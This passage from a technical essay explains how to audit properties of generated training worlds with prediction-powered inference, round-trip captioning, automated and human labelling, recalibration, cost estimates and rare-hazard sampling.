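With λ = 1 the estimate is 2.8% again, and with λ = 0 it ignores the prompts. Statisticians call the second term a control variate. It averages zero over repeated random samples, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, and a well-chosen λ cancels some of the sampling error in the first term. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) shows how to choose λ from the data so that, with enough labels, the estimate is essentially never worse than one from the labels alone.

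If the prompt set is very large and λ has its best value, the variance of the combined estimate is (1 − r²) times the variance of an estimate from the sample alone, where r is the correlation between prediction and outcome. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that r² is also the fraction of labels saved. Because r is squared, even an auditor whose predictions were negatively correlated with the outcomes would save labels.

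| Correlation r | Labels saved | What 2,000 labelled worlds are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2,000 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2,700 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 5,600 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 20,500 |

At r = 0.8 the sample is worth about 2.8 times its size. In the lone-child example r is about 0.5.

The generator limits how high r can go. Even someone who knew q(x) exactly for every prompt couldn't predict the effect of the seed, so r² can't exceed the share of the variance that comes from differences among prompts. The seeds-by-prompts experiment measures that share. For flames in generator B, the setting accounts for only 2% of the variance, so even perfect predictions from the setting would reduce the number of labels needed by only 2%.

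The auditor can raise that limit by predicting from the conditioning text or an opening picture, provided that these exist for every world.

### Mistakes that spoil the correction

The sample has to be random, so the auditor shouldn't select the most interesting prompts or the episodes in which the agent scored badly. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of labelling that depends on the outcome. Using 46,418 observations of house prices, they made expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times more likely to get a label. Every method they tried gave biased answers, including the one that ignored the predictions. Refusals can also bias the sample. If a provider rejects 5% of the sampled prompts, the auditor should record those as prompts with no world and not draw replacements.

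An auditor also shouldn't use the same worlds to improve the predictions and to measure their error. Suppose the sample shows that this generator puts a barbecue in most yards. If the auditor raises the barbecue predictions for yards and then checks them against the same 2,000 worlds, the error will look smaller than it is. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. In their worst case, the intervals were about a third as wide as those from labels alone, and for three of the four quantities, intervals meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so only about half the time.

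The simplest remedy is to tune on one batch of rendered worlds and measure on another. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) proposes a method that consistently gave more statistical power than setting some of the labels aside for training. In outline, the auditor divides the sample into, say, five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four.

Very small samples need extra care. According to Song and colleagues, when the data are normally distributed, the tuned method beats labels alone only if r is larger than 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.02 for 2,000 worlds but 0.14 for 50. The usual variance formula won't show when the tuned method is worse. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that when the auditor estimates λ from the same few labels, the formula always gives a lower variance than the labels alone would, however poor the predictions are.

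### Captioning the world and comparing it with the prompt

The steps above count properties that somebody has already thought of. To find other properties, an auditor can run a round-trip check on the same recordings. A video model that hasn't seen the prompt describes each recording, and a language model then compares the description with the prompt and sorts the differences. For the Japanese railway station, the result might look like this.

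| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Kept | A deep-red train on the nearest track, an inspector in a navy uniform |
| Lost | The passengers' luggage |
| Changed | The inspector stands far from the camera, not close to it |
| Added | A small child alone at the platform edge, an unreadable sign |

A prompt audit can't produce the last row, and many automatic judges wouldn't either, because they score how well the output follows the prompt. *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) prints the instructions for one such judge, which forbid it to apply any requirement that the prompt doesn't state. That rule is fair when comparing generators, but the judge would pass the station without mentioning the child.

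*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), which discusses round-trip tests of video models, recommends specifying in advance what the round trip should preserve and scoring intended changes separately. In a generated world, the intended changes come from the agent's actions and any text sent during the run. For example, if the agent opened a door, the open door doesn't count as something the generator added.

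Captioning also introduces errors. If the generator adds a lone child to 2% of worlds and the captioner wrongly reports one in another 1%, a third of the reported children don't exist, so a person should check the additions that matter. Captioners also leave things out, probably ordinary things most of all, for the same reason that people don't write "yellow banana". Captioning the same recording twice gives a rough idea of how much of the difference between prompt and caption is noise.

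The check is better for discovery than for counting. After finding loose cables, the auditor can add a question about cables to the list and answer it for every recording. The auditor probably noticed cables because this sample happened to have many of them, so the first count may be too high. The reported figure should come from a fresh sample.

### Who labels the worlds

People can label 2,000 short episodes, but labeling 100,000 takes software, such as a video model. The correction used with the prompts also works here, with the video model's labels in place of the predictions. Suppose a hazard appears in 2% of episodes, and the video model catches 80% of those but also flags 3% of the rest. It would flag 4.5% of all episodes, more than double the true rate. The auditor corrects this average using people's labels for a random few thousand of the episodes.

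A judge that accurate helps less than its accuracy suggests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance and the best λ for this case. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate would have about two-thirds more variance than an estimate from the human labels alone, because the false alarms outnumber the real cases. With the best λ, about 0.35, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by 27%.

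The accuracy of such judges on long recordings is an open question, and the best evidence comes from *SLVMEval* (Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took videos made by people, averaging 19 minutes and running up to nearly three hours, and joined the captions of each video's clips into one long prompt. They paired each video with a copy in which some clips were damaged in one of ten ways, such as lowering the contrast or erasing an object. They kept only the 2,472 of 4,239 pairs in which crowdworkers confirmed that the damage was easy to see. Each evaluator had to pick the better video of a pair, so guessing would score 50%.

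The table shows two of the eight automated systems tested. One is OpenAI's GPT-5, given frames from the videos. The other is a round-trip check, which used GPT-5 to compare captions of the videos with the prompt.

| Damage | People | GPT-5, from frames | GPT-5, from captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced the background | 95.0% | 98.9% | 83.8% |
| Changed an object's colour | 96.8% | 84.3% | 68.9% |
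| Erased an object | 86.6% | 72.0% | 68.0% |
| Swapped left and right | 88.2% | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Removed five clips | 84.7% | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| Moved five clips elsewhere | 86.6% | 50.3% | 43.5% |

Replaced backgrounds were the only kind of damage on which any system beat people. Most systems became less accurate as the videos got longer, for every kind of damage except frozen motion. For GPT-5 working from frames, the rank correlation between length and accuracy was −0.68 for lowered contrast and −0.49 for moved clips, but close to zero for erased objects. Matsuda and colleagues describe the systems' decline with length as a general tendency because it wasn't statistically significant on average. People's accuracy also fell significantly with length for five of the ten kinds of damage.

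This test differs from a world audit in that the videos came from people, the task was to compare two of them, and most ran far longer than two minutes. GPT-5 is also a 2025 model, and current ones probably do better. To fit the videos into GPT-5's input, the researchers used software to find the cuts and gave the model only one frame from the middle of each clip. An episode in a generated world usually has no cuts, so the same method could reduce a two-minute episode to a single frame.

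An auditor can avoid this by splitting each episode into ten-second pieces and asking the judge about each one, but this raises the rate of false alarms per episode. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of pieces, it wrongly flags about 11% of two-minute episodes.

Human labellers need checking too. Matsuda and colleagues excluded 227 of their 736 crowdworkers for unreliable answers, and they locked the buttons for confirming the damage until the worker had reached the damaged part of the video. An auditor looking for unknown hazards can't use such a lock, because it requires knowing in advance where the hazard appears. The auditor can instead mix in recordings known to contain a hazard and count how many the labellers miss.

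### When to recalibrate

The measured error is specific to one combination of generator, settings, agent and episode length. If any of these changes, the error may no longer apply, however similar the prompts are.

A change in the prompts is easy to handle if q(x) stays the same. The auditor can reuse the old sample by weighting each kind of prompt by how much more or less common it has become. Angelopoulos and colleagues set out this method in the original paper. If kitchens fall from 50% of the prompts to 30%, each sampled kitchen counts 0.6 times as much as before. The auditor learns more from this than from the data processing argument, which only limits how much a prevalence can change. Reweighting fails if the new batch contains something the old sample lacked, such as boats.

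| What changed | Does the old sample still apply? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of prompts | Yes, if it includes every kind of prompt in the new mix | Reweight it |
| The rewriting step | Only if the auditor logged the conditioning text and predicts from that | Reweight by conditioning text, or draw a new sample |
| The generator, its settings or its filters | No | Draw a new sample |
| The episode length | Only for the part of the episode already measured | Render a new sample at the new length |
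| The agent | No | Draw a new sample with the new agent |
| The model that labels recordings | The recordings do, the labels don't | Label the saved recordings again |

A hosted generator can change without notice, so it is worth rendering the same 200 prompts every week and counting a few properties. If a provider had replaced generator A with generator B, the number of those worlds containing a flame would have risen from about 3 to about 13. A check this small will miss subtle changes. The agent also changes constantly during training, so the developer can label a random 200 of each week's recorded episodes, which requires no extra rendering.

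To make it possible to tell later whether a calibration still holds, the auditor should record:

- the versions and settings of the generator, rewriter and agent, with dates and the episode length;
- how the auditor drew the sample, and which prompts the provider refused;
- the model and instructions that produced the predictions, and whether anyone tuned them on rendered worlds;
- the exact wording of each question, who or what answered it, and how often the labellers agreed;
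- the estimate with and without the predictions, along with r and λ.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting both estimates because agreement between them reassures readers that the predictions haven't changed what is being measured. They add that a narrower interval shouldn't count as evidence that the predictions are accurate.

### The cost of rendering and labelling

Auditing a sample of rendered worlds can be affordable, even though avoiding that expense was the reason for reading prompts. Watching 2,000 two-minute episodes takes 67 hours. If three people label each one, the total is 200 hours, or $4,000 at $20 an hour. Matsuda and colleagues paid about $2,685 for 3,793 tasks, or roughly 70 cents each. A developer about to train an agent on 100,000 episodes can save the sample, which is 2% of the rendering, from episodes that the training run renders anyway.

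Many questions need only a small sample. If people appear in about 60% of worlds, an auditor can estimate that share to within 7 points from 200 worlds, which is under seven hours of video. The same sample would be nearly useless for measuring a property found in 2.8% of worlds, because the margin of error would be about 2.3 points.

The objection is correct that every new generator version needs a new sample, and using the prompts noticeably reduces the sample size only when r is above about 0.5. A small developer who changes generators every month may reasonably calibrate a few properties and leave the rest unmeasured, as long as the audit report lists which properties were calibrated and which were not measured.

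### Rare worlds

A random sample also misses rare worlds. If a hazard appears in 1 world in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 will contain none 82% of the time. By the rule of three, finding no hazard in 2,000 worlds shows only that the rate is probably below 0.15%, which could still mean up to 150 cases in 100,000 episodes. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 worlds without the hazard, or 1,000 hours of video.

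The prompts can help auditors choose which rendered worlds to inspect. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe a method that picks each item to label from those remaining, favours the ones whose outcomes the model is least sure of, and updates the predictions as labels arrive. Every remaining item keeps some chance of being picked, and each labelled item's prediction error is divided by that chance to keep the estimate unbiased. Their first variance formula sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few labels, so they added a correction. In some of their tests, simpler methods did better.

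How much targeting helps depends on whether the rare worlds come from prompts that look risky. Suppose 1% of prompts mention a school gate, and a child runs into the road in 5% of the worlds rendered from them and in 0.05% of the others. The prevalence is about 0.1%, with half the cases from each group. A random sample of 2,000 worlds would contain about two cases. If the auditor instead renders 1,000 school gates and 1,000 other worlds, the school gates would yield about 50 cases, enough to study. But the standard error of the overall prevalence is about 0.07 percentage points with either sample, because with the even split almost all the uncertainty comes from the other 99% of prompts. The best split, about 180 school gates and 1,820 others, reduces it only to 0.054.

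So the objection holds for hazards that arise from ordinary-looking prompts. A developer who needs to find them has to check every recording, not just a sample. If 10 of 100,000 episodes contain such a hazard, a judge that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 3% of the other episodes would flag about 8 real cases and 3,000 false alarms. People could review all the flagged episodes in about 100 hours and remove the real cases before the agent trains on them, but about two hazardous episodes would remain in the training data.
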